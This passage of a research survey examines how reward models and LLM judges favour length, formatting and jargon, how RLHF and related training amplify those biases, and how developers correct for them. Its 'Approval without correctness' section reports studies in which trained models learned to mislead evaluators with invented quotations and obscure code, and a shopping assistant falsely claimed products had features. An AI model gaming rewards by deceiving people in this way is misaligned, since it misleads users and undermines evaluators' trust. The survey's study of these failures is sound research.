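| Feature | Reward models' skew | People's skew | Miscalibration |
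|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | about the same | 13% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | under 44% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | over 50% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much lower | over 50% |
| Sycophancy | below people's | about 50% | 41% |

The average miscalibration over the five features was 39.4%, which implies the upper limit for length.

The labels favoured lists 65.5% of the time, while the reward models favoured structure 89.5% of the time. But people chose structured answers about as often as the models did when the answers differed in little else, so the models' strong preference here is not evidence that they copied people's preferences wrongly. The result is somewhat uncertain because the prompt printed for removing structure asks GPT-4o to remove agreeable language, which may be a copying mistake in the paper.

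The reward models tended to favour the longer version, while people preferred the shorter one in two thirds of pairs, which fits their dislike of padded photo captions. People also mostly rejected jargon, as Cruz and Lombrozo's participants did when it replaced plain words in a complete explanation.

The reward models chose the jargon version slightly less than half the time, although a bonus of 0.18 should have pushed them above half. Either other differences between the two versions counted against jargon, or the models had not learned the bonus. They still chose jargon more than twice as often as people did. A model that picked the jargon version at random in 47.5% of pairs would disagree with the human majority in about 49% of them, and the reward models did no better than this at matching the majority's choice in each pair.

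The human majority is an uncertain standard, especially for length. The published agreement rates imply that all three people agreed on only about 16% of the length pairs left after the researchers removed ties and full splits. Three coin tosses would match 25% of the time, but people could also answer "tie". Some of the miscalibration for length must therefore come from noise in the human votes. The difference in skew is harder to explain by noise, because random votes would have moved people's skew towards 50%, not down to 34%.

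The LLM judges differed from people most on length and vagueness. They also chose the sycophantic version in about 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about 50%.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then correlated the amount of each feature with the choices on these pairs. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model, so on average people slightly disfavoured the features while the model favoured them. The researchers describe the features as nearly three times as predictive of the model's choices as of people's, but the difference in sign matters more.

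### Who labelled the training data

Most of the Skywork labels came from another reward model, ArmoRM, so the reward models may not have exaggerated a mild human taste for jargon. ArmoRM had scored five answers to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring became the chosen and rejected answers. For the second version of the collection, Liu and colleagues removed about 5,000 of these pairs because their prompts overlapped with a test set. ArmoRM had labelled about 71% of the pairs that remained.

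The 54.4% figure therefore mostly describes ArmoRM's scores. People choosing between the same answers might have rejected jargon there too, or they might have favoured it, because technical answers in ordinary data can be better in other ways. The counterfactual pairs were meant to remove such differences. The published figures are not enough to tell which choice people would have made.

In the tests by Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, ArmoRM favoured the version with bold type in 98% of pairs, but the version with a list in only 50.5%. A direct preference for lists in ArmoRM is therefore unlikely to explain the tilt towards lists in the Skywork labels. The lists may often have contained bold type, or the answers with lists may have been better.

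### Averaging over raters who disagree

Suppose 60% of raters choose the elaborate answer 80% of the time, and the other 40% choose it 30% of the time. Overall, raters choose the elaborate answer in $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 60\%$ of pairs, so the reward model learns a bonus of 0.41, which fits neither group. Labels from the larger group alone would give a bonus of 1.39, and labels from the smaller group a penalty of 0.85.

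This is the same problem as an average liking curve that hides two groups of viewers with opposite tastes. Because the bonus for elaborate answers is positive, choosing the higher-scoring answer gives everyone the elaborate one whenever the answers are otherwise equal. That matches raters' choices 60% of the time, whereas giving each group the kind of answer it usually prefers would match them 76% of the time.

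Majority voting amplifies the raters' average preference. If three randomly selected raters judge each pair and developers keep only the majority's choice, the elaborate answer wins 64.8% of the labels instead of 60%. The reward model's bonus for elaborate answers then rises from 0.41 to 0.61, although the raters' preferences haven't changed.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied such disagreements in two datasets with several raters per pair. Raters clearly disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these pairs to find the causes, allowing more than one per disagreement. Differences in length contributed to 38% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Formatting contributed to 20% and 32%, and technical depth to 10% in both.

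Researchers found that reward models favoured one answer about as strongly when raters disagreed as when they agreed. Training on majority votes contributed to this. On MultiPref pairs where raters agreed, a model trained on majority votes gave its preferred answer an average 79% chance of winning, compared with 67% for a model trained on every individual label. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, the largest of the four reward models gave its preferred answer an average 84% chance of winning where raters agreed and 76% where most raters called the pair a tie.

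Pooled labels also lose information about how much each answer matters to people. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) shows that training on comparisons from people with different needs ranks answers by a Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the number of alternatives it beats. In its example, the learned ranking gives too little weight to a minority of low-income students who care a great deal about information on Pell Grants, which help them pay for college in the United States. In the same way, a reward model could favour long answers because a larger group slightly prefers them, even if other readers find them almost unusable.

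### How few biased labels it takes

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues deliberately introduced a format bias to see how it enters a reward model. They started with UltraFeedback, a dataset with scores from GPT-4, and removed every pair containing the pattern they wanted to study. They then added a few hundred pairs in which the chosen answer had the pattern and the rejected answer was the same text without it. The table shows how often the resulting reward models preferred the version with the pattern in 200 test pairs.

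| Biased pairs added, as a share of the data | Preference for bold type | Preference for lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

Added pairs making up less than 1% of the data were enough to create a strong bias, because the other pairs provided little evidence about the pattern. Pairs in which both answers have a list, or neither does, provide almost no evidence of a list's value. After the researchers had removed the ordinary examples, the added pairs were the only direct evidence about the pattern, and all of them favoured it.

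The same few hundred pairs would have less effect on a pattern that was already common in the data. Suppose that in 10% of the existing pairs, one answer uses a list and the other doesn't, and the labels favour the list half the time. Adding 0.7% more pairs that always favour lists would raise the rate to only $5.7/10.7 = 53\%$, which corresponds to a bonus of 0.13. The experiment therefore shows that rare patterns are especially vulnerable, but not that a few biased labels can overturn a large body of evidence about common ones.

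Removing every example of a pattern may not remove the bias either. The model trained without any bold type still preferred it in 57.5% of test pairs. With 200 pairs, this is barely distinguishable from chance, but it could reflect a preference already present in the reward model's underlying language model.

### LLM judges as a source of labels

Preference data often relies on LLM judges, as *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) notes. Liu and colleagues report that more than half of the labels in the 700,000-pair collection behind FsfairX came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If these judges favour elaborate answers more than people do, a new reward model can learn that bias from labels no person checked.

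Zhang, Xiong and colleagues compared human votes in Chatbot Arena with GPT-4's choices in AlpacaEval, a set of tests for chatbots. The answers people preferred were 20% longer on average than the ones they rejected, and the answers GPT-4 preferred were 36% longer. People preferred 63% of the answers with bold type, and GPT-4 preferred 72%. Each preferred 55% of the answers with lists. The two datasets contain different answers, so some of the gap between people and GPT-4 may come from the answers they had to choose from.

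*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five LLM judges the same pairs of answers. In 50 pairs, both answers had the same content, but one was formatted and the other was in plain prose. In another 50, one answer was a version of the other expanded to nearly three times its length. The scores below are the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the formatted or longer answer, minus the share in which it preferred the other. Zero means no overall preference.

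| Judge | Formatting | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Four of the five judges strongly preferred formatting, while their preferences for length varied. With only 50 pairs, the two negative scores for length could easily be due to chance. When the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer one, all five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time, so even those with no preference for padding penalised missing content.

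Two people also judged 30 of the formatting pairs. They preferred the formatted version 57% of the time on average, compared with 73% to 97% for the four judges with a strong preference. This suggests that the judges overvalue formatting relative to people, but Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people chose structured answers about 90% of the time. The two studies used different texts, and two people are a very small sample, so it remains uncertain how much people like formatting for its own sake. The judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

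A judge that prefers a long wrong answer may have missed the mistake. To separate bias from error, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (*Toward robust LLM-based judges*, 2026) counted only cases that a judge had decided correctly before they added a distracting feature, such as extra length, attractive formatting or a citation. They still found substantial biases in both LLM judges and reward models, though the pattern varied by model.

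Judges can look accurate while relying on cues such as how informative an answer is. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested models that compare answers to questions about images. In the original data, the more informative answer was the worse one in only 32% of pairs, and the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers raised the share of such pairs to 50%, accuracy fell to slightly above chance. A check on ordinary data would have missed most of the problem, because the more informative answer was usually the better one.

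Not every test finds that judges reward surface features. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six judges on 11 kinds of bias and found that the strongest generally gave biased answers lower scores than clean ones. These judges scored one answer at a time, whereas those in Soumik's study compared two. Differences in formatting may be more noticeable side by side, though the studies also used different answers. Gao and colleagues also found that training a language model on high-scoring biased answers made it considerably worse, so even occasional mistakes by a judge can do harm if developers train on the answers it scores highly.

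A judge's labels can also favour jargon more strongly than the data it learned from. With a spread of 0.5 in other differences, the answer with the jargon bonus of 0.18 wins 64% of pairs, compared with 54% in the original labels. If developers record only the winner, the new dataset will have the same 64% tilt. A new reward model can keep the same balance between jargon and other qualities if it detects everything the judge did, but if it detects less, it will credit jargon with some of the effect of the qualities it misses.

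## What happens when a model is trained against a biased reward

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more common, so a reward model's bonus for a surface feature changes how the policy writes. The size of the change depends on the size of the bonus, how much the policy's answers already vary, and how strongly training penalises moving away from the starting model.

### How far a reward moves the policy

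Training usually aims for the highest average reward minus a penalty. The penalty is a strength $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the starting model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

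where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Lamparth and colleagues base their analysis of reward bias on this result. To see why it holds, one can rewrite the training objective as $\beta \log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the divergence between the policy and $\pi^*$. Training can't change the first term, and the second is smallest when the policy equals $\pi^*$.

As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose the starting model's answers have a mean length of 200 tokens and a standard deviation of 80, in a roughly normal distribution. The reward model adds 0.002 to the score for every token and ignores everything else. An answer that is 100 tokens longer then scores 0.2 higher, which in the Bradley–Terry model means a 55% chance of winning. That is a mild preference. But with $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds of the longer answer over the shorter one by $e^{0.2/0.1}$, or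 about 7.4. For a starting mean $\mu$, a standard deviation $\sigma$ and a reward of $a$ per token, the new mean length is

$$\mu + \frac{a\sigma^2}{\beta} = 200 + \frac{0.002 \times 80^2}{0.1} = 328.$$

Now suppose that the reward follows an inverted U with its peak at 300 tokens, $r = -0.00001\,(L - 300)^2$, where $L$ is the length. The new mean is a weighted average of the starting mean and the peak:

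$$\frac{200/\sigma^2 + 300 \times 0.00002/\beta}{1/\sigma^2 + 0.00002/\beta} \approx 256.$$

Weakening the penalty has very different effects on the two rewards:

| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Mean length, straight line | Mean length, inverted U |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 213 | 211 |
| 0.1 | 328 | 256 |
| 0.01 | 1,480 | 293 |

With the inverted U, the mean length never passes 300, however weak the penalty. So if raters like answers less beyond some length, their preferences alone cannot explain answers that keep getting longer past that point. Either the reward model failed to learn that decline, or something other than the reward is making answers longer.

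A reward model could easily fail to learn the downturn. In this example, only about 11% of the starting model's answers are longer than 300 tokens, and both answers in a pair are that long only about 1% of the time. Labels on pairs from the starting model would provide a lot of evidence about whether 250 tokens are better than 150, but little about whether 600 are better than 400. A reward model that has learned "longer is better" from the shorter pairs may apply it to the longer ones.

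The size of the scores also affects response length. Doubling every score leaves the reward model's rankings unchanged but raises the mean length in the straight-line example from 328 tokens to 456. Two reward models can therefore rank every test pair the same way and still produce policies whose responses differ greatly in length.

Best-of-n selection works differently because it depends only on how the answers are ranked. In this example, any bonus for length would lead to picking the longest of eight otherwise equal answers, which would average about 314 tokens.

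### How much of the reward gain came from length

In 2023, Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the improvement in reward came from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models against their reward models for WebGPT, Stack and RLCD, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then a common algorithm for RLHF. They sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared average scores before and after training within each band, so that length would explain little of any gain.

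| Dataset | Mean tokens before | Mean tokens after | Gain in reward | Share of the gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 0.82 | 2% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 0.89 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 0.94 | 27% |

On WebGPT, the policy raised its score almost entirely by writing longer answers. Length mattered less on Stack, perhaps because the starting answers were already close to the maximum length. The comparison is rough for both, since few bands contained many answers from both before and after training. But a second run with three times the penalty, which kept WebGPT answers close to their original length, gave similar shares of 15%, 57% and 19%.

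That second run also tests the formula. With a linear reward, tripling the penalty should cut the growth in length to a third. On WebGPT, growth fell more than predicted, from 130 tokens to 20. On Stack it fell only from 54 to 47, and on RLCD it rose slightly, from 35 to 38. The formula describes an ideal end point that real training may not reach, so it predicts the direction of change better than the amount.

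Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a rule based only on length. The reward followed an inverted U, peaking at a target length and falling steadily on either side. With the usual penalty, mean length settled between the starting point and the target on WebGPT (118 tokens for a target of 156) and RLCD (98 for a target of 120), as in the example above. Without the penalty, RLCD answers averaged 163 tokens. An ideal optimiser would have stopped at 120, so the training process itself can apparently make answers longer than the length that earns the most reward.

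Simulated annotators based on OpenAI's models preferred the length-trained policies to the starting models 56% to 64% of the time, about as often as they preferred policies trained with the learned reward models (58% to 63%). These annotators may have been biased towards length, but length alone did not explain their preferences. The longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, even though it was longer on average than the length-trained policy's answer. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged repetitive filler, so the policy had to reach the target length with more descriptive text.

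Lambert, who uses the word "chattiness" for long answers with heavy formatting, argues that critics who say RLHF only changes style overlook how much well-executed RLHF raises scores on popular evaluations.

### Lists and bold type

The same process affects formatting. After planting a few hundred biased labels in a reward model's training data, Zhang and colleagues trained policies against the resulting reward models. They began with a Llama 3 chat model that already used many lists and much bold type. It used even more after DPO training on pairs ranked by the reward models. This happened even with the reward model whose training data contained no examples of lists or bold type.

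A further experiment compared ways of training a model that initially used less formatting. Ordinary DPO used a fixed set of answers from the starting model, while PPO and iterative DPO kept generating new answers from the current policy and scoring them. Both increased formatting more than ordinary DPO did. After one round with 20,000 prompts, iterative DPO had reached a level of formatting similar to that of ordinary DPO with 60,000, and later rounds increased it further.

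A likely reason is that a fixed set of answers limits how much formatting the policy can learn to add. If the most heavily formatted answer in the set has five bold phrases, the labels cannot directly reward an answer with ten. When the policy generates new answers, some will have six, the reward model may score these highest, and the next round of training then starts from a policy that uses more bold type. Adding bold type is also much easier for a policy to learn than being right more often.

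### Wordiness in recent models

These experiments used small models and rewards that developers have since improved. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) tested 76 models available at the end of 2025 on 304 prompts they wrote for which a very short answer is enough, such as factual questions, requests for one line of code, and unclear messages that call only for a request to clarify. They counted how many characters each model wrote beyond the shortest sufficient answer, excluding formatting symbols. When asked for the largest planet in the solar system, GPT-3.5 Turbo just named Jupiter, while DeepSeek-V3.2 added a list of four facts and a closing summary.

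GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest type of chatbot in the test, was the least wordy, with a typical excess of 23 characters. GPT-5.2 had a typical excess of 87 characters and was still among the ten least wordy models. Across the 57 models with known release dates, newer ones were slightly wordier (r = 0.21), but release date explains only about 4% of the variation, and the correlation could easily be due to chance.

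Other figures show much faster growth. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that the average length of output on benchmark questions grows about 2.2-fold a year for ordinary models and 5-fold for reasoning models. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Developers train much of this reasoning on problems with checkable solutions, so its growth provides little evidence about raters. Borisov and colleagues excluded such reasoning wherever they could and used simple questions, which may explain the weak trend they found.

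Neither set of figures shows that the extra text is unwanted. Borisov and colleagues chose prompts where they expected people to want short answers, but they did not collect ratings of the models' actual answers. Some people who ask about the largest planet may be glad to learn how large it is. The variation between models shows that greater ability need not lead to long answers, since several recent models wrote almost nothing beyond the one line of code requested.

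### Approval without correctness

Longer answers waste time, but a policy can also learn to make wrong answers more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. They trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO, then gave people three minutes to judge whether each reading answer was correct and ten minutes to judge each program.

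Training raised the share of outputs that people judged correct, while actual correctness barely changed. People also became more likely to accept outputs that were wrong:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, reward model trained for this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
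| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training changed the surface complexity of the model's outputs, among other things. In one example, the trained model supported its answer with an invented quotation full of economic statistics, and the evaluator gave the statistics as a reason for agreeing. Wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow than before training, which made them harder to read. Evaluators then relied on a few tests of their own, which these programs often passed.

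The reward in the programming task depended only on passing tests and did not directly favour complexity, so the result is not evidence that raters like complex code. Wrong programs benefited from complexity because it made their mistakes harder to find.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast doubt on how far the results apply to ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they examined the code and found that it cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, although passages averaged about 5,000. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question, so the policy could hardly learn to answer correctly. The reward models never saw the passage, so they could only judge whether an argument sounded good.

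Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward model, the full passages, a newer Llama model and an instruction to reason before answering. This time, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. When they kept the newer model but again shortened the passages for the policy and withheld them from the reward model, accuracy stayed near chance, so the full passages account for most of the improvement. They tested only this setting and did not repeat the human evaluation, so people might still have become worse at spotting the errors that remained.

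They also note that the training code limited each program to 384 tokens, which may explain the tangled programs if the policy wrote denser code to fit. Wen and colleagues responded that cutting text and withholding the passage imitate real conditions, in which people cannot check everything. That is true of some rating work, but the published paper did not mention these choices. The experiment is best read as showing what happens when neither the policy nor the reward model can determine what is true.

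*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied a related problem in a simulated shop. An AI assistant advised customers who could see only the prices of products, and training rewarded it for their immediate satisfaction. After training, more than 80% of its answers received the top rating. When the assistant had no information about a feature the customer wanted, it claimed 84.5% of the time that the product had it, up from 20.9% before training. When its information showed that the product lacked the feature, it still made the claim 67.9% of the time, up from 11.8%.

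An LLM judge also found that "empty rhetoric", meaning fluent language that adds nothing, increased by about 40%. This figure is uncertain because people agreed very little about what counted as empty rhetoric. In this setting, empty rhetoric had no clear effect on how good the customers' purchases were. True statements that misled by leaving things out did much more damage.

### Length growth that raters did not cause

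Some training methods treat long and short answers differently even when the labels have no length bias. DPO gives each answer an implicit score, $\beta \log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$, and widens the gap in this score between chosen and rejected answers. An answer's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities. If training raises each token's log probability by 0.01, the score rises by $0.5\beta$ for a 50-token answer and $2\beta$ for a 200-token answer. The same small change per token can therefore widen the gap more when it applies to a long answer.

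This does not favour length in every pair, because a long rejected answer also loses more from a small change to each token. If chosen and rejected answers are equally long on average, the effects may roughly cancel. But when the chosen answer is more often the longer one, as in many preference datasets, longer answers can have an influence out of proportion to their number.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method that generates several answers to a prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. In its original form, it then spreads the resulting credit or blame evenly over the answer's tokens. Suppose two wrong answers each receive blame of −1. Each token of a 100-token answer gets −0.01, while each token of a 400-token answer gets only −0.0025. Long wrong answers are therefore discouraged less per token, and wrong answers tend to grow.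 Short right answers get more credit per token than long ones, which favours brevity when the model is right. Dividing each answer's credit or blame by the same constant, instead of by the answer's length, removes both effects.

GRPO can also magnify a small bias in the reward, because it divides each score's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. Four equally good answers might score 1.00, 1.02, 1.04 and 1.06 only because each is a little longer than the last. After the division, their values are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, exactly what they would be if the differences in score were a hundred times larger. A tiny bonus for length can therefore push the model strongly toward longer answers whenever the answers in a group are otherwise equal.

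Uncertainty may also make responses longer. Borisov and colleagues cite research in which models often wrote more than necessary even when told to be concise, and did so more when they were unsure of the answer. To attribute growth in length to raters, researchers would therefore need to train the same starting model with the same algorithm on a reward without length bias, and compare the results.

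### Image generators and visual complexity

Berlyne's theory concerns what people see, so it applies more directly to pictures than to text. Image generators can also train on preference labels, which record people's choices between two pictures made from the same description. If viewers' liking rises and then falls with complexity, in an inverted U, training should make plain images more complex and overcrowded images simpler.

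*Follow-Your-Preference* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared nine reward models on inpainting, the task of filling in a missing part of a picture. For each picture, a generator produced 16 versions, and the highest- and lowest-scoring versions became the chosen and rejected images for DPO training. HPSv2 favoured bright light, vivid colours and complex, detailed compositions, while PickScore tended to favour the reverse. Both had learned from hundreds of thousands of human choices, so what a reward model learns to favour evidently depends on who made the choices, which images they chose from, and how the model was trained on those choices.

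The better reward model depended on the generator. BrushNet tends to produce vibrant images and FLUX.1 Fill plain ones. The table shows GPT-4's ratings of the results on two sets of test images, BrushBench and EditBench. The last row comes from training on randomly chosen pairs and gives an idea of how much the ratings vary by chance.

| Source of the training pairs | BrushNet, BrushBench | BrushNet, EditBench | FLUX.1 Fill, BrushBench | FLUX.1 Fill, EditBench |
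|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 79.4 | 57.0 | 83.9 | 67.0 |
| HPSv2 | 79.9 | 57.7 | 84.7 | 68.2 |
| PickScore | 82.7 | 59.6 | 84.2 | 67.1 |
| Random pairs | 79.2 | 56.8 | 83.5 | 66.9 |

The vibrant generator improved most with the reward model that favoured simplicity, and the plain one with the reward model that favoured richness. This fits an inverted U whose peak lies between the two generators' usual styles. The evidence is only suggestive, because there were just two generators, the differences for FLUX.1 Fill were small, and GPT-4 rather than people rated the images. Its ratings also covered coherence and how well the image matched the description, so PickScore may have helped BrushNet in ways unrelated to complexity.

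The reward models' own scores fit a similar account. Training BrushNet on PickScore's choices lowered its HPSv2 score, as one would expect if the two reward models scored richness in opposite ways. But training FLUX.1 Fill on either one's choices raised both scores. Perhaps each reward model gives its highest scores at a certain level of richness, and that level is higher for HPSv2 than for PickScore. Both would then score plain images higher as they became richer, and they would disagree only about images that are already fairly rich. Researchers could test this by varying the detail and colour of the same picture in small steps and comparing where each reward model's score and people's ratings peak.

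A reward like HPSv2's could help explain the glossy, saturated look that many people associate with AI images. The generator's original training pictures could also produce that look, and BrushNet's images were vibrant before Shen and colleagues trained it on preferences. Even a reward model that matched the average viewer's ideal would leave many people dissatisfied if tastes vary as much as they did for the grey patterns.

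## Correcting the reward model or the evaluation score

Developers can correct for surface complexity in the scores that rank finished systems or in the reward that trains them. Correcting the scores reduces a wordy system's advantage in the ranking but doesn't change how it writes. A mistake in correcting the reward can do more harm, because the reward shapes what the policy learns to write.

### Adjusting leaderboards for length and style

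AlpacaEval is a set of 805 instructions on which an LLM judge compares each system's answers with those of a baseline system. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the judge's choices. In simplified form, the probability that system $m$ beats the baseline $b$ is

$$P(m \succ b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}, \qquad u = \theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_m \tanh\!\left(\frac{L_m - L_b}{s}\right) + d_x.$$

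Here $\theta_m - \theta_b$ is the system's general advantage, $L_m$ and $L_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of the length differences, and $d_x$ accounts for the difficulty of the instruction. The coefficient $\phi_m$ measures how much length affects the judge's choices. The length-controlled win rate is the average of this probability with the length term set to zero. It estimates how often the system would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

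Suppose a system's general advantage is 0.2, $\phi_m$ is 1, $d_x$ is 0, and its answers are longer than the baseline's by one standard deviation. Then $u = 0.2 + 0.76 = 0.96$, and the system wins 72% of the time. Without the length term it would win 55%. Doubling the difference in length would raise the length term by only about 27%, because the tanh function levels off. But the function never changes direction, so the formula cannot represent an inverted U.

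Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by telling one GPT-4 model to be either concise or verbose. Its ordinary win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its length-controlled win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. The higher correlation is weaker support than it looks, because Arena voters also tend to choose longer answers.

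The arena's developers made a similar correction to their own rankings. In *Does Style Matter?* (2024), Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases to the Bradley–Terry model that ranks the systems. For each feature, they used the difference between the two answers divided by their total. The coefficient for length was 0.249, about eight times the coefficient for lists (0.031), and those for headings (0.024) and bold type (0.019) were smaller still. When they left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Much of the visitors' apparent preference for lists was therefore a preference for longer answers, or for something else associated with length.

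Controlling for style moved the small models GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini below most of the leading systems and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B. The arena made the style-controlled ranking its default in 2025. Some 2026 research on reward models, including three of the studies described below, still used length-controlled AlpacaEval.

Both corrections require separating the effect of length from that of ability. If a system nearly always writes twice as much as its rivals, few comparisons show how it would do at equal length, so the estimate depends on the shape of the formula. A system may also write more because it covers more. The regression would then attribute some of the benefit of that coverage to length and remove it from the score, a possibility the arena's developers acknowledge.

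### Subtracting length from the reward

The simplest correction to a reward model is a flat penalty, which replaces the reward $r$ with $r - \lambda L$ for some constant $\lambda$. It assumes that the bias grows by the same amount with every token. If the bias levels off instead, a flat penalty creates a new one. Suppose a reward model adds 0.02 per token up to 100 tokens and nothing after that, and developers choose the penalty that cancels the bias at 300 tokens:

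| Length in tokens | Bonus for length | Bonus after the flat penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| 200 | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| 300 | 2.00 | 0.00 |

The corrected reward follows an inverted U that peaks at 100 tokens, a pattern found in neither the raters' preferences nor the original reward model's scores.

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* presents FiMi-RM, a method that learns the shape of the length bias before removing it. Its developers first train an ordinary reward model, then a small network that predicts the reward from an answer's length alone. Finally, they train the reward model further to predict people's choices while keeping its rewards uncorrelated with the small network's predictions. They alternate between the two models, training each for eight steps at a time, so that the small network can fit any relation with length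 that remains. If the small network always fit the best possible curve, zero correlation with that curve would mean that average reward no longer varied with length, linearly or otherwise.

The curve comes from a reward model trained on 30,000 pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. Reward rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens. The 2025 preprint of *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* reports a slower, uneven rise from 100 to 200 tokens and a relation indistinguishable from noise beyond 200. The version published in 2026 merges these two ranges into one flatter range, with a slight decline in some cases.

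The curve looks like the rising half of an inverted U followed by a plateau. An inverted U also needs a clear fall, but the curve shows only a slight dip, in a range where the preprint found only noise. The plotted answers end at about 300 tokens, and many current answers are much longer. Even a clear fall would be evidence about a reward model's scores, not about anyone's arousal.

The next table shows how often each reward model agreed with people's choices on held-out pairs. People had chosen the longer answer in 58% of those pairs. ODIN, an alternative to FiMi-RM, gives length a separate score.

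| Reward model | All pairs | People chose the longer answer | People chose the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, uncorrected | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| with a flat penalty | 70.5% | 79.8% | 59.0% |
| with ODIN | 70.1% | 78.6% | 59.5% |
| with FiMi-RM | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| Gemma2-9B, uncorrected | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| with a flat penalty | 67.3% | 79.4% | 51.8% |
| with ODIN | 67.8% | 76.8% | 56.7% |
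| with FiMi-RM | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

FiMi-RM came closest to treating the two kinds of pair alike, and it lost almost no overall accuracy. It also improved policies when its developers used the reward models to label data for DPO training. The Qwen policy's average answer fell from 254 tokens to 174, and its length-controlled win rate against the starting model rose from 58.6% to 62.2%. The rise in its ordinary win rate, from 61.7% to 67.3%, is more convincing because the GPT-4 judge had no correction for length and the answers had become much shorter.

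### When raters want the longer answer

FiMi-RM's agreement with human raters fell by 7 to 12 percentage points on pairs where the raters had chosen the longer answer. Its developers attribute the fall to the loss of a shortcut, since a model that always picked the longer answer would score 100% on those pairs. But some raters chose the longer answer because it was better, and accuracy alone doesn't distinguish those choices from the rest.

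The main objection to removing all influence of length can be put in numbers with the earlier example in which length and useful information have a correlation of 0.7. Consider the raters who care only about information, $I$, and give 7.94 points for each standard deviation of it. Their ratings correlate with length only because informative answers tend to be longer. To remove that correlation, a method has to turn the reward into

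$$r' = 7.94\,I - 5.56\,L.$$

$r'$ scores the shorter of two equally informative answers higher by 5.56 points per standard deviation of difference in length, although these raters do not care about length. The correlation between the reward and the information in an answer falls from 1 to 0.71. Removing the correlation with length is the right correction only for raters who value length for its own sake, and ordinary preference labels do not identify those raters.

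This objection applies directly to ODIN, which Lichang Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024. ODIN adds two small output layers, called heads, to one language model. The reward model still learns from people's choices, but training also pushes the length head's score to track the length of the answer and the quality head's score to be uncorrelated with length. Developers then discard the length head and train the policy on the quality head's score.

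Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, keep the length head and let the prompt decide how much it counts. A third head reads only the prompt $x$ and produces a weight $w(x)$, so that the reward for answer $y$ is

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + w(x)\,\ell(x,y),$$

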